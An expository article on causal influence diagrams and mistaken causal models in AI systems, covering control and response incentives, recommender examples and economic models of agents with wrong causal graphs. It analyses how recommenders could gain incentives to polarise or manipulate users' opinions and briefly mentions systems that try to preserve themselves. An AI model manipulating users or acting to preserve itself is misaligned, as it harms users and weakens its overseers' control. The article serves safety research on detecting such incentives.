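# Mistaken causal models in AI systems: misspecification by design and spurious correlations learned in training

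## Causal models, influence diagrams and incentives

A causal model describes which things in a situation cause which others. People rely on causal models whenever they plan, and an AI system that pursues an objective behaves as though it relied on one too. For example, a program that picks posts for a news feed acts as if the choice of post affects whether the reader clicks and the colour of the reader's front door does not. The causal model that fits a system's behaviour can differ from how its environment works. It may omit a real causal connection or include a false one, and the system will then ignore things that matter to its objective or react to things that don't.

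An AI system's causal model can be mistaken by design, when a developer makes the system learn or plan as if some causal relation were absent or different, usually so that it will disregard an effect of its own actions. The model can also become mistaken in training, when the system comes to rely on a correlation in its data that does not reflect the causal relation the task depends on. The tools for analysing both cases come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality and from decision analysis, which uses influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses these diagrams to predict how a system trained on a given objective will behave.

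### Observing and intervening

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, without forming cycles. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines causal graphs so that an outside intervention on a variable can affect the variables downstream of it but not those upstream. A full model also specifies, for each variable, the probability of its values given the values of its direct causes.

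In a hypothetical garden, it rains on half the days, and the owner runs the sprinkler on 80 per cent of dry days and 20 per cent of rainy ones. On dry days, the grass is green 60 per cent of the time with the sprinkler and 10 per cent without it. On rainy days, it is always green with the sprinkler and green 90 per cent of the time without it. A neighbour who only watches will find green grass on 68 per cent of the days when the sprinkler runs and 74 per cent of the days when it doesn't, and may conclude that sprinklers are slightly bad for lawns. If he controls the sprinkler himself and runs it regardless of the weather, he will get green grass 80 per cent of the time with it on and 50 per cent with it off.

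The two calculations for a running sprinkler differ only in how they weight the weather:

P(green | sprinkler = on) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68

P(green | do(sprinkler = on)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80

P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X is x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x from outside. A running sprinkler is evidence of a dry day while the owner controls it, but not once the neighbour does. The weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes the correlation between the sprinkler and the wet grass a misleading measure of the sprinkler's effect. Someone who had also recorded the weather, and knew that it affects both, could have calculated the 80 per cent without intervening on the sprinkler.

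That last piece of knowledge is causal, and records alone cannot supply it, however many there are. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) follows Pearl in ranking questions by how much knowledge they require. Predicting one variable from another requires only the joint probabilities. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires a graph whose arrows are causal. Answering a counterfactual question, about what would have happened in a case already observed, also requires knowing the deterministic mechanisms that connect the variables.

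### Mr Jones and his lawn

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are the utilities it maximises. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into decisions, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected utility.

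The Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members apply these diagrams to AI safety, explains them with the example of a man watering his lawn. As Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe it in the group's series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Mr Jones sees the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived, then decides whether to run the sprinkler. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass. The sprinkler also affects the grass, and his utility is how green the grass is. When he decides, he knows whether the newspaper has arrived, but its arrival affects nothing else.

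One can ask four questions about any variable in this diagram. The first is whether it has *value of information*, meaning that the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. Formally, the best attainable expected utility must be strictly higher with an arrow from the variable to the decision than without one. Both the forecast and the weather itself meet this condition, since knowing either would help Mr Jones decide. The question does not apply to the greenness of the grass, because the grass depends on the decision and an arrow back to the decision would create a cycle.

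There is a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy reacts to it, meaning that intervening on the variable while holding the policy fixed would change the decision in some circumstances. Tampering with the forecast would change when Mr Jones waters, and so would changing the weather, provided the forecast picked up the change.

A variable has positive *value of control* if the best attainable utility rises when the agent can also choose how that variable depends on its direct causes. Mr Jones would benefit from controlling the weather, and from controlling the forecast too, since he could make it more accurate.

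He can do neither, of course, and so value of control is a poor guide to what he will try. An *instrumental control incentive* is an incentive to influence a variable that the decision can actually reach, because doing so raises utility. The 2021 definition asks us to imagine the decision split into two copies, one acting on the world only through the variable X and the other acting by every other route. If changing the first copy would change expected utility, whichever optimal policy the agent follows, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, the condition is

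E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

where U_{X_d} is the utility that results when X takes the value it would have had under some decision d, and the decision's other effects stay as the policy has them. For the lawn the answers come out like this:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | yes | yes | yes | no |
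| Forecast | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Newspaper | no | no | no | no |
| Grass | not defined | no | yes | yes |

An agent can also change a variable as a side effect, without any incentive to change it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the same fire. Bob would not light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if Alice's car were certain to burn anyway. He therefore intends the payment and not the damage to the car, even if he foresaw both. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for this kind of intention is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive. The distinction matters for AI systems because removing an agent's incentive to influence something does not by itself remove the influence.

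### Reading incentives from the arrows

For each of the four concepts, Everitt and colleagues give a criterion that requires only the diagram's arrows and no probabilities. The criteria for instrumental control and response matter most when a causal model contains mistakes.

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. (X may itself be the utility, as the grass is.) For example, a recommender's utility might be the number of clicks. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so a path runs through the opinions and the system may have an incentive to shift those opinions. Posts that stir up strong emotions could increase clicks simply because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

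To test for a response incentive on X, one first deletes the arrows into the decision from useless observations, meaning those that add no information about any utility the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if a directed path from X to the decision remains. An observation can correlate with the utility and still be useless. In an example from the 2019 paper, a system recommends a calorie intake from the step count on a fitness tracker. It also observes an estimate of distance walked, which the tracker computes from the step count alone. The estimate surely correlates with how active the user is, but it adds no information to the step count.

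This criterion can be used to find responses to variables that the agent does not observe. Suppose a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Among these applicants, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education and therefore grades, and gender affects neither school nor grades. Gender is an input but does not help predict grades, so its arrow to the prediction is removed and there is no incentive to respond to it. Race is not an input, but the path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the predictor may have an incentive to respond to race. If it does, every optimal predictor would give some applicants a different prediction had their race been different. Removing high school from the model's inputs removes this path.

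If the path is missing, the incentive can be ruled out, because no probabilities could produce it. But when the path is present, the theorems guarantee only that *some* probabilities would produce the incentive, and the actual probabilities may not be among them. For example, if Mr Jones's forecast is no better than a coin toss, he has no reason to heed it, even though the arrows are all in place. A diagram is therefore said to "admit" an incentive, while a model with specified probabilities "has" one.

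Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that their graphical criteria can overestimate incentives, indicating some that don't exist. They cite Christopher Meek's theorem that when a graph permits a correlation, almost all probability distributions produce it, and they think the theorem could likely be adapted to incentives. This looks too hopeful for response incentives. If water is cheap enough that Mr Jones does best to run the sprinkler whatever the forecast, slightly different probabilities will not change that, so the forecast is useless across a whole range of cases rather than in a few rare ones. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so it represents an overwhelming reason to manipulate users in the same way as a negligible one.

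Ruling an incentive out is more reliable, though it also depends on assumptions. The theorems apply to an agent that optimises perfectly and makes a single decision. They can still cover a long task, because the choice of a whole policy can be treated as one decision, but the single-decision restriction matters when several components adapt to one another. In the actor-critic method of reinforcement learning (training by reward), the actor chooses actions to get a high score from the critic, which learns to predict reward. Under the single-agent test, the actor has no control incentive on the state of the environment, because its utility is the critic's score, yet it behaves as if it had one.

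The diagram must also get the causal structure right, not just match the statistics. Suppose a decision D fixes X exactly, and X alone fixes the utility. If we redraw the diagram with arrows from D to X and from D to the utility, and none from X to the utility, every policy produces the same probabilities as before, but the diagram no longer shows a control incentive on X. Everitt and colleagues use a pair of diagrams that differ in this way to argue that the arrows must reflect the environment's full causal structure.

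### The environment, the agent and the analyst

So far the diagram has represented the facts, but an agent's behaviour depends on what it believes the facts to be. Ward and colleagues note that the same kind of diagram can represent either the agent's subjective picture or objective reality, and they use a case from the philosophical literature to show how the two can differ. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. A diagram of the facts has a path from Louis's driving through the pedestrian's death to the outcome he wants, but Louis's own diagram does not, because he does not know who the pedestrian is. Nobody would say that he ran the man over in order to kill his uncle.

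The *true causal structure* is the causal graph, with its probabilities, that governs the agent's actual environment. The *implicit causal model* is the causal structure for which the agent's behaviour would be optimal, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) formalise both in much this way in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their account, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its own model, but the true structure determines the consequences. They see no reason in principle to expect the two to match. They explicitly use the agent's model to track its behaviour, without making any claim about its architecture.

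Defining the model by behaviour makes sense because, on this view, agents are systems that adapt. In *agency from a causal perspective*, another post in the lawn series, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues imagine replacing Mr Jones's grass with a type that needs less water. If he waters because watering makes the grass green, he will change his habits. If he went on as before, his implicit model would still be of the old lawn, whatever he said about the new one. More than one model may fit the same behaviour, and *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows when a decision-maker's preferences over interventions determine a single model.

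An agent can know everything about the effects of its actions in training and still have the wrong implicit causal model. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical system chooses between two treatments, having learned exactly how each affects patients' blood pressure and the outcome it maximises. It then meets patients taking a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Under the true causal model, the first treatment succeeds in these patients with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. A different model agrees with the true one on everything the system could learn from the training population, but gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. A system guided by this model would choose the worse treatment, and nothing in its training would have penalised it for having that model.

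Economists also separate the facts from the agent's model when they study human decision-makers. In *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021), the decision-maker interprets data through her own fixed causal graph. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), the decision-maker is uncertain which causal model is true and revises her beliefs as she sees what her interventions do. How long an AI system's mistakes last depends heavily on which of the two it resembles.

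Developers and safety researchers also use a diagram to predict an agent's behavior, and this analyst's model can be wrong about the environment, the agent, or both. For example, a question-answering system can affect the world because people read its answers. Everitt and colleagues point out that a respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy may scare off investors and so cause the bankruptcy. An analyst might think such a system is safe because it only answers questions, and so draw no arrow from the answer to the state of the world. If the system's reward depends on being right, the missing arrow completes a path from answer through world to reward, and the system could have an incentive that the analyst had ruled out. *Discovering Agents* (2022) offers algorithms that use experiments to check whether a proposed diagram accurately describes a system of agents.

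An analyst who knows the environment perfectly can still misjudge an agent's incentives by assuming that the agent shares this knowledge. If the agent's implicit model lacks an arrow that exists in the true diagram, the true diagram may show a control incentive that the agent does not have. A diagram of the agent's own model would correctly omit that incentive, but it would also omit the side effects that occur through the missing causal link.

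## How a missing, added or reversed arrow changes an agent's incentives

An agent chooses the policy that is best according to its implicit causal model, and that policy then runs in the true causal structure. If M is the true structure and M′ the implicit model, the agent picks

π* = argmax_π E_{M′}[U | π]

and on average it gets E_M[U | π*]. Its incentives therefore depend on M′, while what happens to the agent and to everyone else depends on M. It follows that a mistake in M′ matters only if it changes the choice of policy. An agent can have an arrow wrong for years and behave exactly as a well-informed agent would, until conditions change and the two models recommend different things.

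In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) assesses instrumental control incentives in a model of the real environment and intent in a model of the agent's beliefs. The same graphical test serves for both, but predicting what a mistaken agent will try to do requires applying it to the model of the agent's beliefs.

### Missing arrows and side effects

Suppose a recommender chooses one post to show a user and earns clicks in two periods, now and later. A neutral post earns 0.5 clicks now and 0.5 later. A polarising post earns 0.45 now, but it shifts the user's opinions, which raises later clicks to 0.8.

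If the recommender's model includes the arrow from post to opinion, it expects 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks from the neutral post and 0.45 + 0.8 = 1.25 from the polarising one. It shows the polarising post, and it has a control incentive on the user's opinions, because the same post would earn only 0.95 if opinions stayed as they were. Now delete the arrow. The recommender expects 0.5 clicks later whatever it shows, so the polarising post is worth 0.95 to it and the neutral post still 1.0. It shows the neutral post, and the user's opinions stay put. (This assumes that the recommender expects the click rate of a user with unshifted opinions. The rate it would learn from data under the wrong graph is a separate matter.)

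A designer who wanted to protect users would be pleased with this, but the result depends on the polarising post being slightly less popular at the outset. If it earns 0.55 now instead of 0.45, the recommender shows it with or without the arrow:

| Polarising post's clicks now | Arrow from post to opinion | Expected total, neutral | Expected total, polarising | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | present | 1.00 | 1.25 | polarising |
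| 0.45 | missing | 1.00 | 0.95 | neutral |
| 0.55 | present | 1.00 | 1.35 | polarising |
| 0.55 | missing | 1.00 | 1.05 | polarising |

In the last row, the recommender predicts 1.05 clicks but gets 1.35 because the user's opinions shift after all. It had no incentive to shift them, but did so as a side effect. Carey similarly describes how a system with no intention of changing preferences may still change them if users already want to click on the persuasive videos.

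Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover both kinds of influence. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable, relative to a baseline policy, if every optimal policy leaves the variable more than a threshold distance from its value under the baseline. A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if the variable and some utility are both downstream of the decision, even if no path leads from the variable to the utility. The definition uses a single model. The natural way to adapt it to an agent with a mistaken model is to find the optimal policies in M′ and then measure the distance in M.

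It also matters which arrow is missing. Deleting either the arrow from post to opinion or the arrow from opinion to clicks breaks the path from post to clicks, and the recommender's expected totals are the same in both cases. The two deletions have different effects, however, if the designer subtracts a penalty whenever opinions shift and the recommender plans using its own model. With the post that earns 0.55, a recommender that has the whole path gains 0.35 by polarising, so any penalty above 0.35 will stop it. One that lacks only the arrow from opinion to clicks predicts a gain of 0.05, so any penalty above 0.05 will stop it. One that lacks the arrow from post to opinion predicts no shift and therefore no penalty, so it will show the polarising post however large the penalty is.

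The penalty works only if the agent's model includes the effect of its choices on users' opinions, so it can't be combined with the remedy of leaving that arrow out. As Carey points out, penalising impact on a variable gives the agent a control incentive on it, since the agent now has a reason to keep the variable near its baseline. This incentive can go further than the designer intended. If politically motivated authors are pushing users towards extremism, a recommender with such a penalty has a reason to suppress their posts, which some designers would want and others wouldn't.

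### Reversed and added arrows

Imagine a barometer that reads high or low and weather that is sunny or wet, with each value equally likely and the two in agreement 90 per cent of the time (high with sun, low with rain). The true arrow runs from the weather to the barometer. An agent with the arrow reversed can account for every record of past readings just as well, because the chance of sun given a high reading is 0.9 on either view. The two models disagree about what happens when the agent takes hold of the needle:

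P(sun | do(barometer = high)) = 0.9 in the agent's model

P(sun | do(barometer = high)) = 0.5 in the true structure

If the agent values a sunny day at 1 and a wet day at 0, it will give up as much as 0.4 to force the needle high, and it will gain nothing. Forcing the needle also makes the reading useless for predicting the weather. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home on a high reading normally gets wet one time in ten. If the agent does this after forcing the needle, it still expects those odds but gets wet half the time.

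An agent that instead mistakes a cause for an effect overlooks a real means of control. For example, if it mistakes a thermostat's dial for a thermometer, it has no incentive to turn the dial, even when the room is too cold.

Swapping the two models in the first recommender example shows the effect of an added arrow. Polarising posts still shift opinions, but opinions now have no effect on clicks, and the recommender's model wrongly includes an arrow from opinions to clicks. The recommender shows the polarising post because its model predicts 1.25 clicks. The post gets 0.95, while the neutral post would have earned 1.0, and the user's opinions shift anyway. This is arguably worse for the user than a missing arrow, because the system now has an incentive to influence opinions and would look for posts that do so more effectively.

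If the false arrow leads from the decision to something the agent can't affect, or from a variable nobody cares about to the utility, the agent only wastes effort. Suppose an agent has ten hours, and each hour of useful work adds 1 to its utility. Each hour of a pointless activity adds nothing, but the agent believes it adds 1.2. The agent will spend all ten hours on the pointless activity, expecting 12 and getting 0. If it believed the activity added only 0.9, it would spend no time on it and lose nothing. The loss therefore depends on how large the agent believes the false effect is, as well as on which arrows are wrong.

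### One set of data, two sets of incentives

The agent with the barometer could discover its mistake by moving the needle a few times. Other mistakes can't be detected by any experiment that the agent's own decision allows. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of diagrams in an appendix, and Carey repeats them in his thesis with equations.

The pair with a missing arrow has already come up: the two diagrams give the same probabilities under every policy, but only the true one shows a control incentive on X. In the equations, the decision D is 0 or 1, X copies it, and the utility is X + D in the true diagram and 2D in the rival, so both recommend D = 1 for a utility of 2. If D stays at 1 while X takes the value it would have had under D = 0, the true utility falls to 1, and in the rival diagram it remains 2. (The appendix also credits X with positive value of control. That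 requires X to be able to exceed 1, since otherwise the agent already has the highest utility it could get.)

Like the medical system whose patients' blood pressure was held constant by a drug, an agent with the rival model goes wrong only when something else fixes X. If choosing D = 1 cost 1.5 and X were stuck at 0, the agent would still choose 1 because it expected a net gain of 0.5, but it would lose 0.5.

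In the pair with a reversed arrow, Y causes X in the true diagram and X causes Y in the alternative. The agent observes X before choosing the decision D, and the utility depends on X and D. Again the probabilities are the same under every policy. The true diagram admits a response incentive on Y because it contains a path from Y through X to D, and the alternative does not. The example's equations don't create this incentive, however, because the utility is again X + D. The best decision is therefore 1 whatever X is, and no optimal policy has to respond to anything. A utility that rewarded the agent for matching D to X would create the incentive.

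The amended example also shows that an agent can respond to Y without any incentive in its own model to do so, which the appendix does not discuss. An agent with the rival model, in which Y has no effect on what it sees, will still match its decision to X. Since Y does affect X, changing Y will change the decision. The true causal structure determines what affects the agent as well as what the agent affects. A grade predictor whose implicit model has no link between race and high school can therefore still respond to race, as long as it uses high school and the link exists in reality.

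Causal knowledge is also necessary for designing incentives for other people. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier, such as job applicants who learn that a software company's screening program counts open-source contributions. If contributing to such projects makes people better engineers, the program encourages improvement. If skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more, applicants can raise their scores without raising their skill, which Miller and colleagues call gaming. They measure the improvement that a classifier f brings about as

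I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the quality that the company cares about, and say that f incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero.

The main theorem concerns any procedure that can always find a classifier that induces people to improve a chosen quality, or correctly report that none exists. The procedure is given the joint probabilities of the variables and the cost to people of each change they might make. Suppose it is known which variables are connected by arrows, but not which way the arrows point. For a connected pair A and B, let B be the quality to improve, let changes to A be free, and let all other changes be too expensive to be worthwhile. If A causes B, some classifier will induce people to change A in a way that raises B, and the procedure must return one. If B causes A, no change to A can affect B, and the procedure must report failure. Running the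 procedure once for each connected pair therefore reveals the direction of every arrow. Observational data cannot do that in general, so a procedure that always succeeds must use causal knowledge from another source.

The proof assumes that whenever A causes B, some change to A would raise B on average. This holds for a broad family of models, but not for all. If B is A multiplied by random noise that averages zero, for example, A affects only how widely B varies. Miller and colleagues also warn against judging a classifier by whether it uses features that cause the quality. A classifier that uses only an effect of the quality can still encourage improvement if people find it easier to change the cause and the effect together than the effect alone.

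Researchers on agent incentives have cited this theorem for a broader claim. In a footnote to *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) cite it for the claim that inferring incentives without causal assumptions is impossible. In the series about Mr Jones's lawn, Everitt and colleagues cite it for the claim that some types of incentive can be inferred only from a causal model, and add that this is true of most types. They also list extending the theorem to other types of incentive as future work. This is a more accurate description of the current state of research, because the theorem is about designing classifiers for people, not about the incentives of an AI agent.

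In both pairs, the two diagrams give the same probabilities under every policy but different incentives, so nobody could work out a control or response incentive from those probabilities. The same is true of value of control. Value of information is the exception. Everitt and colleagues note that their results about it do not need the diagram to be causal, presumably because an observation is useful whenever it carries information about the utility, whichever way the arrows between them point.

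### Predicting incentives from outside

An analyst who applies the true diagram to an agent whose model lacks an arrow may predict an incentive that the agent doesn't have. If the agent's model instead contains a false arrow, the analyst will see no reason for the agent to pursue something that it is pursuing.

Even with the right diagram, an analyst who relies on value of control or value of information can predict incentives that an agent does not have. Carey and colleagues make this criticism of their group's own 2019 definitions of incentives, which amounted to those two concepts. Under those definitions, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could cause that, and a pilot has an incentive to observe the altitude even when the altitude sensors are beyond repair.

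An analyst can also miss an incentive because of where they draw the agent's boundary, as with the actor and critic in reinforcement learning. Carey finds the same problem in Q-learning, a method that learns to estimate each action's future reward and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole system, it may have a control incentive on the future state of the environment. If the agent is only the part that picks the action, the effect on that state counts as a side effect, even though the machine is the same and any harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

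When checking for control incentives, an analyst who is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the agent's model should err on the side of drawing it, because extra arrows can create paths from the decision to the utility but cannot remove any. This produces more false alarms, and it doesn't help when the agent has a false belief that the analyst hasn't thought of.

Carey thinks incentive models suit cases where experts know which variables affect which, but not by how much. This is common in AI design, because many of the arrows follow from the designers' choices about what the system observes and what it gets rewarded for. Experts who know less than that can't draw the diagram. They don't need one if they have plenty of experimental data, because they can measure unfair or unsafe behaviour directly. Carey also thinks some situations don't fit a fixed diagram, because what causes what depends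 on how earlier events turned out.

Carey counts the concepts as a success because they bring together worries that researchers had treated separately. A recommender that manipulates preferences, a predictor that makes its own predictions come true and a system that tries to preserve itself can all have a control incentive on something that their designers would prefer them to leave alone. He rates the concepts' practical use as only a partial success. By 2024 a handful of projects had applied them to machine-learning systems, including a recommender in a toy model. He explains that to make a recommender disregard its effect on preferences, a developer needs either the system's own causal model of that effect or knowledge of how preferences would develop without it. He observed that most leading systems did not use causal models, and that user data may be expensive. Even a system that has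 the relevant knowledge may store it across millions of weights, where developers cannot easily read or change it.

It is also difficult to measure how strong an incentive is. In the recommender example, we could calculate that the polarising post would earn 0.95 clicks if opinions stayed as the neutral post leaves them, because the example specifies how clicks depend on posts and opinions. For a real user, we would need to know how they would respond to one post if they held the opinions that another post would have produced. Nobody can show the same user both posts in the same circumstances, so any estimate needs further assumptions about how opinions and clicks work. The graphical test avoids this problem only because it doesn't measure strength.

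An agent's incentives at one decision can also depend on what it does at others. Carey considers a lock with the combination 9-9, which an agent opens by choosing one digit and then the other. If the agent has entered 9, it has a control incentive on the remaining digit. If it has entered 8, it has none, because the lock will stay shut whatever it enters next. When there is no path, the agent has no control incentive at that decision, whatever it does at the others. But when there is a path, telling whether the agent has the incentive requires knowing its policy, which depends on its model. An agent that believes the combination is 8-9 will enter 8 and then deliberately enter 9, although by then no digit can open the lock.

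## What happens when a wrong causal graph is fitted to correct data

The agents in the last section had the wrong arrows and fixed beliefs about the probabilities that went with them. An agent that learns from experience would instead estimate the probabilities from its data. Consider again the recommender that believes its posts have no effect on opinions and always shows the polarising post, which earns 0.55 clicks now. With fixed beliefs, it predicted 1.05 clicks in total and got 1.35, which might have alerted it to a problem. If it estimated the later click rate from its own records, it would find a rate of 0.8, because its posts have shifted its users' opinions, and it would correctly predict 1.35 clicks. It would also predict 1.30 for the neutral post, which would actually earn 1.00, but it never shows that post, so it never gets the data to correct the prediction.

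*Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2016), an economics paper, presents a general model of such agents. In it, a decision-maker fits a possibly wrong causal graph to accurate long-run data and acts on the result. Spiegler borrowed the mathematics from statistics and artificial intelligence, but the agents in his examples are people, firms and governments.

Call the agent's graph R and the true joint distribution of the variables p. The agent's belief is

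p_R(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x_R(i))

where x_R(i) stands for the variables that R treats as direct causes of xᵢ. Every factor on the right is a true conditional probability, which the agent has measured without error. The mistake comes from multiplying them together, because the product is correct only if the variables really are independent in the ways that R implies. More data would make the factors more precise, but they are already perfect.

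The graph determines which effects the agent measures, but their size and sign come from the data. An agent whose graph contains every true arrow plus some false ones will therefore end up with correct beliefs, as Spiegler (2014) notes in an early version of *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*. It will measure the effects represented by the false arrows and find that they are zero. The false arrows in the last section did harm only because the agent also had a false belief about the size of the effect.

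### The dieter's dilemma

Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, considers a person deciding whether to take a dietary supplement. Health is good with probability 1/2 whether or not the person takes it. The level of a certain chemical in the blood is abnormal only in unhealthy people who don't take the supplement, so the supplement hides a sign of bad health without improving health. Good health is worth 1 and the supplement costs k, so the best choice is not to take it.

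The true graph is supplement → chemical ← health. The agent reverses the second arrow and believes supplement → chemical → health. To predict what the supplement will do for her, she works out how it affects the chemical and then how healthy people with each chemical level are:

p_R(healthy | choice) = Σ p(level | choice) × p(healthy | level), summed over the two chemical levels

Suppose that a share α of people take the supplement. All of them have a normal level, as do half of the people who don't take it. Nobody with an abnormal level is healthy. The people with a normal level are the healthy half of the population plus the unhealthy people who take the supplement, who make up α/2. The healthy proportion of this group is

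p(healthy | normal) = (1/2) / (1/2 + α/2) = 1/(1 + α)

Putting these together gives

p_R(healthy | supplement) = 1 × 1/(1 + α) = 1/(1 + α)

p_R(healthy | no supplement) = 1/2 × 1/(1 + α) + 1/2 × 0 = 1/(2(1 + α))

The perceived gain is the difference, 1/(2(1 + α)), although the true gain is zero. It also depends on how many people take the supplement:

| Share taking the supplement | Forecast of good health with it | Forecast without it | Perceived gain |
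|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When few people take the supplement, a normal level is an excellent sign of health, so the supplement, which guarantees a normal level, looks valuable. As more people take it, a larger share of those with normal levels are unhealthy, and the apparent benefit shrinks.

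If the supplement costs 0.3, some people will take it but not everyone. If nobody took it, the perceived gain would be 0.5 and people would start, and if everyone took it, the gain would be 0.25 and people would stop. People are indifferent when the perceived gain, 1/(2(1 + α)), equals the cost k. The share who take the supplement is then α = (1 − 2k)/(2k), which is two thirds when k is 0.3. Below that share the supplement looks worth buying and above it does not, so the share should return to two thirds after a disturbance. Each person who takes the supplement is 0.3 worse off. Everyone takes it if the cost is below 0.25, and nobody does if the cost is above 0.5.

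This outcome is a *personal equilibrium*, a long-run distribution p in which every action that the agent takes with positive probability has the highest expected utility according to p_R, where p_R comes from p itself. If everyone took the supplement, nobody would have an abnormal level, and the data could not show what an abnormal level meant. Spiegler therefore refines the definition by supposing that people occasionally choose an action by mistake, and takes the limit as these mistakes become very rare. He proves that a personal equilibrium always exists, though it may require the agent to mix actions, as it does here when the cost is 0.3. *Subjective Causality in Choice* uses the same kind of equilibrium to recover an agent's graph from its choices.

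The agent's incentives still follow from its implicit model, but the probabilities in that model now depend on the agent's own past behaviour. The incentive to take the supplement is twice as strong in the first row of the table as in the last, even though the graph and the environment are the same in every row.

Spiegler's 2014 draft applies the same reversed arrow to a government that chooses between austerity and expansion. The example assumes that growth is high half the time regardless of policy, and that debt is high only when expansion coincides with low growth. A government that believes debt causes low growth will see a benefit in austerity. The calculation is the same as the one above, and the perceived gain in the chance of high growth is again 1/(2(1 + α)), where α is now how often the government chooses austerity. A government with perfect statistics could therefore go on believing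 that austerity raises growth when it doesn't. Because the example assumes that austerity has no effect on growth, it isn't evidence about whether austerity works in reality.

### When the errors cancel out

In the dieter's dilemma, everyone's forecast is wrong, but the average forecast is correct. When two thirds of people take the supplement, those who take it expect to be healthy with probability 0.6, and those who don't take it expect to be healthy with probability 0.3. The average is 0.5, the true rate. Economists often say that people with correct expectations can't be *systematically fooled*, meaning that their forecasts aren't too high or too low on average. *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (Spiegler, 2016) asks when this is also true of people with a wrong causal graph.

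When an agent fits a wrong causal graph to correct data, its average forecasts are correct for every possible distribution if and only if the graph is *perfect*. A graph is perfect if any two variables it shows as direct causes of a third are also linked by an arrow. The chain supplement → chemical → health is perfect because no variable in it has two causes.

Half of the proof follows from the fact that an agent with a perfect graph gets the overall frequency of each variable right, even if it gets the relationships between variables wrong. Averaging its forecasts of a variable over everything it might observe therefore gives the correct overall frequency of that variable.

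Spiegler constructs a case in which an imperfect graph produces forecasts that are wrong on average, which we can picture as a safe with two keys. The safe opens only if both keepers turn their keys. On half of all days they both do, and on the other half neither does, with very rare exceptions. An agent watches the first keeper and forecasts whether the safe will open. Its graph has an arrow from each key to the safe but none between the keys, so the agent assumes the keepers act independently. It forecasts a 50 per cent chance of opening when the first key turns and zero when it doesn't. Its average forecast is therefore 25 per cent, but the safe opens on half of all days. An agent whose graph had no arrows would forecast 50 per cent every day and be right on average. Adding true arrows to a wrong graph can therefore make an agent's average forecast less accurate.

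An imperfect graph isn't always a mistake. If the keepers acted independently, the same graph would give correct forecasts. The theorem identifies which graphs can produce systematic error, and the error occurs when the agent treats two dependent causes as independent.

Spiegler's main application is monetary policy. Suppose a central bank can follow a safe policy, which keeps inflation low, or a risky one, which produces high inflation with probability 0.8. Output rises when inflation is higher than the public expected and falls when it is lower, apart from a little random noise. The public sees which policy the bank chose, but believes that output affects inflation and that the bank cannot affect output. The public's graph is policy → inflation ← output, which is imperfect.

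If the bank commits to choosing between the safe and risky policies at random, with equal probability, inflation is high 40 per cent of the time. The public correctly expects low inflation after the safe policy. After the risky policy, the probability of high inflation is 0.8, but the public puts it at 0.4 because it attributes movements in inflation to output and uses the overall frequencies of output instead of the frequencies under the risky policy. Its average forecast across the two policies is therefore 0.2, when the true average is 0.4, and the surprise raises average output. If the bank always chose the risky policy, the public would not be surprised, because the overall frequencies would be the same as the frequencies under that policy.

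In the published version of *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (2020), Spiegler also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a single forecast to be right on average under every distribution. The condition ignores any variable that is upstream of neither the agent's observation nor the variable being forecast. Whenever two unlinked causes among the remaining variables share an effect, the graph must imply that neither cause carries any further information about the forecast variable once the agent has made its observation. In the monetary example, the public's inflation forecasts can therefore be biased, but its output forecasts cannot. If the variables are jointly normal, the average forecasts are correct whatever the graph.

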